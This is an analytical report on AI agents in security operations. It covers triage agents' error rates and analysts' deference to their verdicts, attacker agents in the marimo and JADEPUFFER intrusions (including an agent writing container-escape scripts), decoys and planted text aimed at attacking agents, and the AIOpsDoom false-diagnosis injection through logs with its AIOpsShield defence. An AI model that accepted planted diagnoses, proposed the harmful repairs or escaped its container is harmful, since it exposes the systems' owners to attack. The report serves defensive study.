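The effect of a 3% miss rate depends on how many alerts are in the queue and what share of them are harmless. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026) cites a Vectra AI survey in which organisations reported receiving an average of almost 3,000 alerts a day and leaving 63% of them unaddressed. Vectra sells detection tools, and the figures are respondents' own estimates, but 3,000 is a reasonable number for an example.

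If 1% of those alerts come from attacks, the SOC receives 30 attack alerts and 2,970 harmless ones each day. The table applies error rates from the benchmarks to this queue.

| Source of the error rates | Attack alerts missed per day | Alerts sent to analysts per day | Closed alerts for each missed attack alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplest design tested by Tsegai and colleagues | 12 | 21 | About 250 |
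| AIDA | 0.9 | 64 | About 3,100 |
| *SIR-Bench* agent | 0.9 | 820 | About 2,500 |

Even the two better agents would wrongly close about six attack alerts a week. They would leave analysts with very different amounts of work, because each percentage point of false alarms adds about 30 alerts a day. With the *SIR-Bench* agent, analysts would have to review 820 alerts to find 29 that came from attacks.

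With the *SIR-Bench* agent's error rates, 99.96% of closed alerts would be harmless. This percentage is a poor measure of the agent's skill, because 99% would be harmless even if it closed every alert. Random spot checks would also be inefficient, since an analyst would have to reinvestigate about 2,500 closed alerts, on average, to find one mistake.

An agent that misses one alert may still catch the attack, since an intruder may set off several. If an agent missed 3% of attack alerts and its errors were independent, it would miss every alert from an attack that set off three only about three times in 100,000. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same model reads all three alerts and may lack the same evidence each time. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, all five original designs missed the same 26 attack alerts. An attacker who finds a technique that the agent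 classifies as harmless can keep using it.

### When the agent says an alert is harmless

An obvious safeguard is to have an analyst check the agent's verdicts. Banstola and colleagues studied analysts in the university SOC doing this during their normal work. They examined 108 tickets from 2026 that six experienced analysts had chosen to run through the agent. The agent mostly used GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small model that the SOC could run on its own hardware.

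The analysts reused at least part of the agent's report on 91% of the tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommended action on 69%. They often knew something the agent didn't. The agent was uncertain about 40 alerts, and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a type of network tunnel that looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary at a university, where students run their own devices. In another case, the agent reported malware on a computer because the alert contained a reference link about that malware, and the analyst caught the mistake.

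The researchers estimate that the agent saved its heaviest users 30–50% of their time per ticket, although this relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the manual work takes. The agent became much more popular once it attached screenshots of its sources, which let analysts see that a result was real without repeating the search.

These analysts often corrected the agent, mostly by downgrading its suspicions, but they accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but nobody reinvestigated the tickets independently, so we can't tell from the data.

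Antipov's article, which also cites the Vectra survey, reports a controlled experiment in which analysts missed three times as many attacks when an AI had given a verdict of "safe" as when they worked without its advice. The source is probably a randomised trial at Microsoft, described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), because the figures in that paper fit Antipov's claim.

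Bono recruited 167 professional security analysts to each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 worked unaided and saw the emails in random order. A second group of 56 also saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, and their queue began with the emails the agent had classified as malicious. The remaining 59 saw the emails in that order but without the verdicts, and did not know an agent was involved. Analysts in all three groups could earn more by working quickly and accurately, and they got four times as many points for catching a malicious email as for recognising a harmless one.

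The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors. In each analyst's queue, he gave one malicious email a fake verdict of "not malicious" and one harmless email a fake verdict of "malicious", both with plausible explanations. Bono also told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts wrong when shown the verdict | Analysts wrong when unaided |
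| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly called an email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the unaided analysts (last row). By contrast, correct "harmless" verdicts made analysts more accurate. Only the differences for "harmless" verdicts were statistically significant.

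The groups were small, and each analyst saw only one planted miss, so the 46% represents about 26 people. The order of the emails may also explain part of the gap. Analysts who saw the verdicts came across the planted miss during a long run of harmless emails, which could have made them less alert. Bono could have tested this by comparing them with the group that had the same order but no verdicts, but the published breakdown gives only the unaided group's results.

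The basic finding is still easy to believe, because people defer to automated advice in many other settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. Overruling a security agent nearly always takes extra effort, since the analyst has to redo the investigation to justify the decision.

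Bono concludes from the trial that if analysts mostly agree with the agent's benign verdicts, there is little point in showing them those emails, and the agent should close them by itself. Microsoft's product already did this. Bono calculates that with a perfectly accurate agent, analysts would then find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. If the agent misses 20% of attacks and is wrong in 20% of its malicious verdicts, and the queue contains more malicious emails, the figure falls to 3.1.

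This policy is sensible if analysts' time is scarce and the agent rarely misses anything. But in the same trial, analysts' review caught many of the agent's misses. Suppose the agent wrongly calls 20 of 100 malicious emails harmless. At the rates in the trial, analysts who see the agent's verdicts would catch about 11 of those 20, and analysts who don't would catch about 17. If the agent closes the emails itself, analysts would catch none of them. Bono found no statistically significant loss of recall from automatic closing, even with the less accurate agent, but a trial with groups of this size could easily miss a real loss.

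Human approval is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears. Companies usually require it for actions such as disabling an account, but closing an alert may not count as one. Even where approval is required, the trial gives little reason to rely on it. Analysts accepted 54% of the planted false alarms, and the unaided group did about as badly on the same emails. If the agent had proposed containment in those cases, human reviewers would have approved it about half the time.

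Better explanations may not solve the problem, because an engineer told Thurner and colleagues that a model can explain a wrong verdict persuasively. Screenshots are more trustworthy, but they show only what the agent found. When agents missed attacks in tests by Tsegai and colleagues, it was often because their searches had found nothing. A SOC could instead ask analysts to record their own verdict before they see the agent's. That would make the review independent, but it would take up most of the time the agent saves, so it is practical only for a sample of alerts.

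A random sample would contain very few missed attacks, as the worked example shows. The SOC could learn more from the sample by adding simulated attacks to the queue, as Bono planted errors in the trial, and counting how many the agent and its reviewers wrongly close.

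## Intrusions carried out by attackers' agents in 2026

A SOC that wrongly closes one alert may still catch a slow intruder later, but it is less likely to catch an agent that can go from a stolen password to a copied database in minutes. In 2026 Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, published detailed accounts of two intrusions in which it believes an agent did the technical work.

### From a notebook to a database

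On 10 May 2026 an attacker broke into a server running marimo, an open-source tool for writing and running Python code in a web browser. Older versions of marimo let anyone who could reach the server open a command line without a password. According to Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, the attack had four stages:

1. The attacker took over the marimo server and found two sets of cloud credentials on it.
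2. Those credentials gave access to an AWS service that stores secrets, from which the attacker retrieved a private login key.
3. The key opened a bastion, a gateway server through which staff reach an organisation's internal machines.
4. A password saved on the bastion opened an internal database, and the attacker copied its contents.

The last two stages took 113 seconds. Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, says the whole attack took under an hour, but the times in the report add up to about 69 minutes. The Hacker News reports "a little over an hour".

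The attacker began using the stolen credentials 48 minutes after leaving the marimo server, then finished in less than six minutes. Clark suggests that the attacker spent the 48 minutes moving the credentials from one set of tools to another. A person may have done that, since Clark attributes only the later part of the intrusion to an agent.

### The JADEPUFFER ransomware

In July, Sysdig reported a ransomware attack by an operator it named JADEPUFFER. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker's AI agent got in through a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building applications on language models, that let strangers run code on the server. The agent searched the server for passwords and keys, copied Langflow's own database and tried default passwords on neighbouring services. It also set the server to contact the attacker every 30 minutes.

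The main target was a different server, which ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a service that stores other programs' settings. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's password and created its own administrator account in Nacos. It encrypted all 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then started deleting whole databases.

The agent had generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the settings by paying. According to a comment in the agent's code, the deleted data had been backed up to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a backup.

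Sysdig initially said that a language model had driven the operation "end-to-end". Clark later clarified that a person had set up the attacker's servers and chosen the victim, according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*. Someone had also obtained the database password in an earlier break-in and given it to the agent.

JADEPUFFER returned to the same Langflow server later that month, this time with a purpose-built encryption program. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the program targeted about 180 file types, including those that store trained AI models. When the program failed to download, the agent looked for another way to run it. In under five and a half minutes, it wrote and revised a series of scripts for breaking out of the container, the isolated environment where Langflow was running.

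### Real victims and decoys

Security companies often set up decoys, also called honeypots: vulnerable servers that exist only to record attacks. An intrusion into a decoy shows what attackers can do, but nobody loses anything, and the decoy may be easier to break into than a real company's servers.

The marimo server was probably a decoy, although Clark does not say whether it was. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) describes decoy marimo servers that the company set up in April, with fake AWS keys on them. Sysdig also recorded the May attacker's activity on the marimo server, in AWS and on the bastion, which would be easiest if the company owned all three. They could also have belonged to a customer that used Sysdig's software throughout its systems.

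JADEPUFFER's Langflow server looks like a decoy too. It contained text planted for an intruder to read, and it was still vulnerable when the attacker came back after Sysdig published its first report. But Clark calls the database server a production system. Sysdig has not disclosed the victim, as ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* notes, so outsiders can't confirm the damage. If the Langflow server was a decoy and Clark is right about the database server, the attacker used a decoy to attack a real organisation.

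Reports from the autumn are stronger evidence that agents have breached real organisations. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks involving AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure. Victims are more likely to notice and report an attack that worked, so these five cases are not a reliable guide to how often such attacks succeed.

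In September an agent scanned a Spanish firm for vulnerabilities and then accessed its files, according to *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The AI company Perplexity blocked an agent looking for AWS credentials, but related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies, according to *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026).

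Google's threat researchers say that Russian-speaking hackers used a system called exploit_agent to run the first fully automated cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Sysdig had made a similar claim about JADEPUFFER four months earlier. "Fully automated" has no agreed meaning, and which attacks qualify depends largely on whether the term includes choosing the victim and obtaining the first password.

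### An agent or a skilled person with scripts

Speed alone does not prove that an agent carried out an intrusion. In April, an intruder who appeared to be working by hand stole the credentials from one of Sysdig's marimo decoys in under three minutes. The intruder seems to have mistyped a command, paused for six minutes between sessions, and returned over an hour later to read the same file again, as a person might.

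Some of Clark's evidence about the May intrusion is weak. Nothing on the bastion identified the application, so Clark argues that the attacker guessed the names of the database's tables, as a model might from its training. But the attacker requested a list of the tables eight seconds before copying the first one, and may have taken the names from that list.

The attacker's commands also put markers between results and cut off long output. Both would help a model, which can only take in a limited amount of text, but Clark accepts that a well-written human script might do any one of these things. Clark finds the combination more convincing, especially alongside a stray note in Chinese that translates as "See what else we can do". Clark thinks it unlikely, given the pace, that a person wrote the note, but someone with prepared commands might manage eight sessions in 113 seconds, or about one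 every 14 seconds.

The evidence about JADEPUFFER is stronger because the agent dealt with failures that a script's author would have had to foresee. At 19:34:36 it failed to log in to the administrator account it had just created. The program meant to encode the password had probably not run, which would have left the stored password blank. Twelve seconds later, the agent tried a default account and encoded a simpler password. After another 19 seconds, it deleted the broken account, created a new one using a different method to encode the password, and logged in successfully.

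JADEPUFFER made different corrections for several unrelated problems, including a reply in an unexpected format and a database that could not be deleted because another one depended on it. A script can retry a failed step or switch to a prepared alternative, but writing one to handle all of these problems would have been a lot of work for an attack on one server.

The agent's code was also full of comments explaining its choices. These comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have requested each piece from a chatbot and pasted it in. Morin (2026) argues in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* that this way of working leaves noticeable pauses while the person thinks. Gaps of 12 and 19 seconds leave a person very little time to think.

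The operator's mistakes also make it less likely that a skilled person was behind the attack. An experienced extortionist would have kept the encryption key and made sure the ransom could be collected. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, so a model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to an active wallet, and Clark cannot tell whether the operator controls it. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thinks the operator was an amateur who let a model run without checking these details (quoted in Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*).

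An agent therefore very probably carried out JADEPUFFER's technical steps, and probably the last part of the May intrusion. Both conclusions rely on recordings made by Sysdig, which sells software to detect such attacks. Morin expects attackers to learn to fake the traces that models leave, which could let a person pass as an agent.

### Defences that failed and defences that would have worked

Many alert rules count suspicious actions from one internet address. In May the attacker evaded such rules with Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs at many locations. Twelve requests for secrets came from 11 addresses in 22 seconds, so no address made more than two. A rule that counted requests per credential would have caught the burst, because the attacker had only two sets of credentials. The attacker also used one login key from six addresses in under two minutes, which a similar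 rule could have detected.

Rules that match a known sequence of commands have a different weakness, because an agent can write new commands for each target. Clark recommends looking instead for what the attacker is trying to do, such as reading credentials or copying a database.

The exposed credentials did more harm than the weak alerts. The marimo server stored credentials that could retrieve a key to the bastion, a gateway server, and the bastion stored the database password. A tool for running Python code rarely needs access to a gateway's keys. If the owner had applied least privilege, the intrusion would probably have ended at the first machine, however fast the agent was.

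Installing patches promptly would have fixed the flaws used in both intrusions. The marimo developers had released a fix about a month before the May attack, and the Langflow flaw had been on the US government's list of actively exploited vulnerabilities since May 2025. But the first attack on a marimo decoy came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the developers announced the flaw, so patching can't always be fast enough, and keeping such tools off the public internet is safer. Patching Langflow might not have protected JADEPUFFER's victim either, since the attacker already had the database password and could have connected from another machine.

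Network separation would have helped that victim more. Its database accepted administrator logins from the internet, which Clark says no organisation should allow. In the May case, a bastion that accepted connections only from the organisation's own network would have refused the attacker's logins, even with the right key.

Backups were the only way to recover the settings that JADEPUFFER encrypted, though they would not have prevented either attack. They have to be offline or unchangeable, because an agent with an administrator's password may be able to delete any backup it can reach. Restoring a backup also loses any changes made after it was created. This can be expensive for AI models, which Clark estimates cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild. Heath Renfrow, a security chief interviewed in *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026), says organisations should regularly test that they can recover.

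### How fast defenders would have to be

Security companies use cases like these to argue that defenders need agents too, because people respond too slowly. Sysdig recommends that security teams take 5 seconds to detect a cloud attack, 5 minutes to investigate and 5 minutes to respond. It set that target in 2023, after concluding that the average cloud attack took 10 minutes or less.

The target is a vendor's recommendation, and real teams may be much slower. In the simulated SOC in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the median time to contain an attack was 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. The table applies the target and this median to the May intrusion, in which the attacker finished copying the database at about 19:32.

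| Event that raises the alarm | Time of alarm | Response at Sysdig's target speed | Response after 28.7 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search for credentials on the marimo server | 18:24 | 18:34 | 18:53 |
| First use of the stolen AWS credentials | 19:27 | 19:37 | 19:55 |
| First login to the bastion | 19:31 | 19:41 | 19:59 |

The timing of the first alarm would have mattered more than the speed of the response. If the first event had raised an alarm, even the slower team could have cancelled the credentials half an hour before the attacker used them. An alarm at either of the later events would have been too late for both teams and for the automatic version of the simulated SOC, which had a median time of 8.9 minutes.

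But defenders can't count on a 48-minute pause. Without it, the attack would have taken about 21 minutes, and a team that needed 28.7 minutes would have failed even with the earliest alarm. This is the best argument in the May case for responding automatically.

Some commentators overstate what the JADEPUFFER case shows about the speed of attacks. Roey Eliyahu, who runs Salt Security, told ITPro that the time between the first warning and serious damage is "now measured in seconds, not hours". The 31 seconds in Clark's report was how long the agent took to correct one failed login. Clark does not say how long the whole attack took, but the agent spent about eight minutes just looking for a way out of the database's container.

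An automatic response also doesn't need an agent. A SOAR playbook could revoke a credential within seconds of it suddenly being used from many addresses. An agent would be more useful when the alarm is ambiguous and somebody has to investigate before acting, but agents make mistakes in those cases. The automatic version of the simulated SOC managed to contain only about half as many attacks as the slower version.

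Attackers' agents may be easy to notice. Otto reports Google's finding that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. This gives defenders a better chance of an early alarm, but the alarm only helps if a person or an automated system acts on it.

### Decoys and planted text

An attacking agent reads text from the systems it breaks into, so defenders can use indirect prompt injection against it. Pasquini and two colleagues proposed this in a 2024 paper, *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*. Their decoy services sent replies containing text meant to make the attacker's agent waste time or expose its own machine.

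Planted text can also help to identify agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes vulnerable servers placed on the public internet with planted instructions for any agent that broke in. A script would ignore the instructions, and a person who followed them would usually respond more slowly than a model. Whether an attacker follows the instructions, together with how quickly it responds, is better evidence that it is an agent than the style of its commands.

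JADEPUFFER's agent responded to planted text in real attacks. Clark reports that, in sessions weeks apart, the agent read text on the target and took an action that made sense only if it had understood the text. Clark does not say what the text was, but the text evidently did not stop the attack.

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, tested a wider set of tricks, including misleading descriptions of valuable machines, bait designed for language models, and traps that keep an agent in a loop. They also got agents to run code the defender supplied, which could give the defender access to the attacker's machine. That would be risky, because the machine may belong to another victim. JADEPUFFER attacked the database server from a Langflow server it had already taken over, so a counterattack could have hit the Langflow server's owner.

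Any defence that relies on a model obeying planted text may also weaken over time. To protect legitimate users, developers are trying to make models ignore such text, and attackers will benefit from the same improvements.

Fake credentials don't have this problem, because the agent only has to try them. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) discusses a test by the security company Horizon3.ai in which models took obvious fake passwords and keys 83–100% of the time, while people took the bait about 37% of the time. The bait reduced people's attacks on real targets by 22%, but it did not draw the models away from real targets. An agent can pursue several targets at once, so it may use both the fake key and the real one.

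Decoys are therefore more useful for raising an alarm than for protecting real systems. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake key, so false alarms are rare, and a simple script can respond without waiting for an investigation. If the marimo server had held a fake AWS key beside the real ones and the attacker had tried it first, a script could have cancelled the real credentials before the attacker retrieved the key to the bastion.

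## Planting a false diagnosis in system logs: the AIOpsDoom experiment and its defence

An attacker can mislead a company's own agent more easily than a defender can mislead an attacking agent. The defender has to hope that the attacking agent finds the planted text, whereas the company collects strangers' text in its telemetry and gives it to its own agent. Pasquini and two colleagues, who had earlier proposed planting text against attackers, studied attacks on companies' agents with three other researchers and presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They planted false diagnoses in the telemetry of three test applications, and in about 90% of trials the agent investigating the errors proposed the harmful repair the researchers had chosen.

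The researchers named their attack tool AIOpsDoom, after "AIOps", the industry term for the use of AI in IT operations. They also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes text written by outsiders from telemetry before an agent reads it. Both tools are open source, so they are available to attackers as well as to companies that want to test their own agents.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker in the experiment is an outsider who can use only the application's public website. They don't know which agent or model the company uses, and can't see which parts of a request the application records. Earlier studies of poisoned telemetry assumed that the attacker had already broken into part of the system.

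The attack requires a company that uses an agent to investigate incidents, a public website or similar interface, and at least one telemetry record that includes something a visitor sent. Almost every website meets the last condition, because well-designed applications record the input that led to an error so that engineers can diagnose it. If a login fails and the log omits the username, engineers cannot tell whether one customer forgot a password or a thief is trying thousands of accounts. If a page is missing, they need to know which address the visitor requested. An attacker can therefore get text into telemetry by causing errors on purpose.

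Telemetry injection differs from log injection, an older attack that uses special characters to forge log entries or cut them short. In telemetry injection, the entry is well formed and true, since somebody did try to log in with that username, so format checks don't stop it.

AIOpsDoom first records the kinds of request that the application accepts. It then sends many faulty versions of them, with the planted text in the fields that a visitor can alter. In one run on a social-network application, it sent 120 requests and left the text in 29 telemetry records. An attacker who wants to reach the agent has no reason to keep this traffic inconspicuous. In the main experiment, more than 100 errors in a minute raised an alert that started the agent, and the attacker's own requests were enough to trigger the alert.

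The attack also worked without that alert. It succeeded in all 10 trials in which 30 failed logins in a minute raised the alarm instead, and in 11 of 15 trials in which there was no alert and the agent ran on a schedule. Both tests used the agent and model that had best resisted the attack in the main experiment.

### Why a false diagnosis works better than an order

The researchers first tried the usual prompt-injection phrases, which order a model to ignore its instructions or pretend to be something else. None of the ten phrases they tested systematically worked, even though they chose the combination of application, agent and model that was easiest to attack and turned off the model's external filters. The agent recognised the requests as malicious and suggested countermeasures in 54% of runs, and ignored the planted text in another 43%. There were only about 30 runs, so the phrases'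 true success rate could be as high as 10%, but the false diagnosis succeeded in all 15 runs on the same combination.

AI developers train models to resist text that tries to replace their task, but a false diagnosis doesn't try to replace it. The agent is already looking for a cause and a repair, and the planted text supplies a plausible cause and a repair that would make sense if the cause were real. The attacker also creates errors that fit the explanation. If the text blames the web server's software for missing pages, the agent will find many missing-page errors in the telemetry.

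The agents rarely treated repair advice in a username as suspicious, as a careful engineer would. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking is when an AI system earns credit for a task without properly doing it. In CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for the dust it collects, so it drops dust and picks it up again. Such shortcuts normally exist by accident, but in this attack the attacker provides one, and the agent takes the ready-made answer instead of analysing the rest of the telemetry.

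That explanation may be right, but the experiment did not measure reward, and the agents may simply have accepted what they read as true. The difference matters for the choice of defence. Training a model to investigate more thoroughly might stop it from taking shortcuts, but a model that accepts the log as true also needs a way to identify which text came from an outsider.

### The 180 trials

The experiment used the three demonstration applications in AIOpsLab, Microsoft's framework for testing such agents: a social network, an astronomy shop and a hotel-reservation service. The researchers tried two agents on each. One was a ReAct agent, and the other, Flash, also supervises its own workflow and can learn from past failures. Both could read telemetry and run commands, and both used either GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. In each trial, the attacker wanted one of three harmful repairs:

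- installing software from a source that the attacker controls;
- replacing a program with an older version that has known security holes;
- weakening a setting, for example by turning off encryption for the checks that monitor a service's health.

The researchers ran each of the resulting 36 combinations five times on fresh virtual machines, for a total of 180 trials. Another OpenAI model judged whether the agent's repair matched the one the attacker intended. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. The following totals come from the results for each combination in the extended version of the paper by Pasquini and colleagues.

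| Application | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | Overall success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social network | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 97% |
| Astronomy shop | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 92% |
| Hotel reservations | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 82% |
| All three | 86 of 90 | 76 of 90 | 90% |

The published figures differ slightly, but not enough to change the conclusion. A chart in the conference version shows 13 failed runs out of 60 on the hotel application, which implies a success rate of 78% instead of 82%. Koetzle and Pasquini's blog post for the RSAC security conference, *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, gives an overall average of 89.2%.

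The hotel application was harder to attack because outsiders could write only to its traces, which recorded only the address of each request. Web addresses can't contain spaces, so the planted text arrived with codes in place of spaces and punctuation. This encoding made little difference to GPT-4o, but GPT-4.1 ignored the garbled text more often. Most of the difference between the two models comes from this application. On the other two applications, the attack succeeded in 97% of trials with GPT-4o and 92% with GPT-4.1, so the newer model gave little protection when the text was easy to read.

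In the astronomy shop, most attacks that failed did so because the planted text never reached the agent, which had a lot of other telemetry to read. Across all 180 trials, agents recognised the attack only a few times.

An attack counted as a success in these trials if the agent settled on the attacker's repair. The trials did not go on to exploit the resulting vulnerability. The applications also had no real faults, so there was little to suggest a diagnosis other than the planted one. This setup is realistic because an attacker can choose a time when nothing else is wrong, but the success rate could be lower during a real outage, when there is an actual cause to find.

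### Newer models and detectors

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and newer ones are better at resisting planted commands. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, running each one five times on each of 32 texts planted in AWS logs and error reports. Many of the texts were disguised as steps from a company's repair manual. The models could request any command, but the test software intercepted dangerous ones before they ran. The table shows the results for five of the models and a comparison using logs without an attack.

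| Model | Tried to run the planted command | Tried to run any dangerous command | Did so on harmless logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 99% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 88% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 0% |

The other three models tried to run the planted command in 12% to 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 was no more likely to run dangerous commands when there was an attack, so most of its 16% may be unrelated to the planted text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied the planted command and detected the attack in 72% of attempts, but it still ran other risky commands that it did not run on harmless logs. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns, so some of them may have been reasonable steps in an investigation.

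Telling the agents to report their findings without fixing anything reduced the rate to 2% or less for every model except Llama, which still tried to run the planted command 30% of the time. But Shah counted only commands that the agents tried to run. An agent could pass this test and still recommend the planted repair to an engineer, which would count as a successful attack in the AIOpsDoom experiment.

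A model's resistance to planted instructions may be a poor guide to its resistance to false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two attacks on an agent using GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time, and false data 49%. The false data imitated the structure of a tool's output, so the model mistook the attacker's text for a trusted detail, such as the name of a message's sender. This is only indirect evidence about remediation agents, because the tasks involved email, banking and travel instead of servers, and AIOpsDoom doesn't need to forge any structure.

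None of these tests repeats AIOpsDoom on a current model, so its success rate today is unknown. It is probably below 90%, given how much newer models differ from GPT-4o in Shah's test, but an attacker can try again after a failure. The attack's lowest success rate was 9 of 15 trials, against a Flash agent with GPT-4.1 on the hotel application.

Pasquini and colleagues ran three separate prompt-injection detectors on every line the agents read. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed every attack, and the research system DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three blocked any harmless lines. Developers train such detectors mostly on ordinary prose written to take over a model, whereas the planted text appears inside a log entry and is worded only as an explanation of an error.

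The log format seems to hide planted text from detectors. Microsoft's detector caught one of Shah's 32 texts and Google's caught none, but both caught the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Logs reach the model through the results of an agent's tools, which Amazon's detector did not inspect.

### What a human reviewer would see

Pasquini told CyberWire that a person should confirm any high-stakes action and that companies should limit what their agents can do. But the attack makes a reviewer's job harder, because the agents often added true details to the false diagnosis. In one run, the planted text blamed the web server's software. The agent looked up which release the server was running and included it in the report's explanation. An engineer who checked the release number would find it correct and might then trust the rest.

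Other reports were convincing too. One connected the errors to a recent restart of the web server. Another advised engineers to test the harmful repair on a trial system before the live one, which is sensible advice for any repair. The repairs can also look routine. Engineers often go back to an earlier version after a failure, and the downgrade had the highest success rate of the three attacks, at 93%.

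Pasquini and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers would accept these reports, but Choi and colleagues provide some evidence from coding agents. They attacked Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI with a malicious code change and a forged record of a harmless one. All three agents asked the user for approval before merging the malicious change, but the reasoning they displayed described the forged record, which made the change look safe. In a separate test, an automated checker referred 14 of 108 attacks to a person, and gave the right reason for only one of the 14.

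A reviewer who opens the original log entry has a much better chance of spotting the false diagnosis, because a username containing an explanation for an outage looks odd. The approval screen could show this entry beside the diagnosis and highlight the words that came from a visitor. Reviewers would still have to look at it, and the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial often accepted wrong verdicts even with the original email in front of them.

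### How AIOpsShield cleans telemetry

AIOpsShield removes everything that an outsider could have written, without trying to decide whether the text is hostile. It does this in four steps, the first three before the agent is deployed.

1. **Sending markers.** The defender runs AIOpsDoom's own software against the application, with a unique, harmless marker in place of the planted text.
2. **Finding tainted fields.** AIOpsShield collects all the application's logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker, including encoded versions of it. Wherever the marker turns up, an outsider can write to that field.
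3. **Making templates.** A language model writes a pattern for each kind of log entry that contained the marker. The pattern separates the fixed words from the parts that vary, and gives each variable part a name, such as "username".
4. **Replacing the text.** When the agent requests telemetry, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates and swaps any tainted value for a label. The same value always gets the same label.

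The marker might be simpler than the text a real attacker would send, so in the third step the model also receives five versions of the entry with random characters in place of the marker. Conventional software then tests the pattern on these versions and, if the pattern fails, sends it back to the model. For telemetry in a strict format that software can read directly, AIOpsShield derives the template without a model.

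Here is how a failed login would look at each stage, in a simplified form of an example from the paper.

| Stage | Log entry |
| --- | --- |
| Setup, with the marker | `14:17:29 [error] Login failure: user CANARY is not registered` |
| Template | `(time) [error] Login failure: user (username, untrusted) is not registered` |
| Real attack, before cleaning | `14:17:29 [error] Login failure: user (false cause and harmful repair) is not registered` |
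| Real attack, after cleaning | `14:17:29 [error] Login failure: user User#12 is not registered` |

The agent can still see that a login failed, when it failed and why. If User#12 appears in 300 other entries, the agent can see that too. But it never receives the false diagnosis, so it can't act on it. Engineers can still read the original entry, because AIOpsShield changes only the agent's copy.

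AIOpsShield uses a language model only during setup, when the telemetry contains no text from outsiders. After that, conventional software does the matching and replacement, so an attacker can't manipulate it with clever wording, as they could a detector that uses a model to judge each entry.

The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel application and 132 for the astronomy shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded.

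### Fields and templates that the setup gets wrong

That result is less impressive than it sounds because AIOpsShield looks for tainted fields with the same software that AIOpsDoom uses to attack them. The repeated attacks therefore mostly reached fields that the defence had already found. The test is good evidence that replacing the text works when a field has a correct template, but an attacker using different software might find a field without one.

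Pasquini and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the defender knows more than the attacker. The defender can read the application's code and add any pages that the software missed, while an outsider has to guess. This argument is reasonable for a small application whose owners do the work carefully, but weaker for a large one that changes every day. Each release may add new error messages, so the company would have to repeat the setup or accept gaps. Some records also appear long after the request that caused them. If a nightly job writes customers' names to a log, a setup that runs only in the afternoon will miss those entries.

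One gap could be enough for the attack to succeed. In the astronomy shop, AIOpsDoom produced only about five or six tainted records per 100 requests, and the attack still succeeded 92% of the time.

A template can also be wrong. AIOpsShield replaces text only in entries that match a template, so if an attacker's text contains something the pattern does not allow for, the match may fail and the agent may receive the original entry. The researchers instruct the model to write patterns that resist such tricks, but they say they can't guarantee the patterns are correct and recommend that a person check them. Some telemetry may be too unstructured for any template to work.

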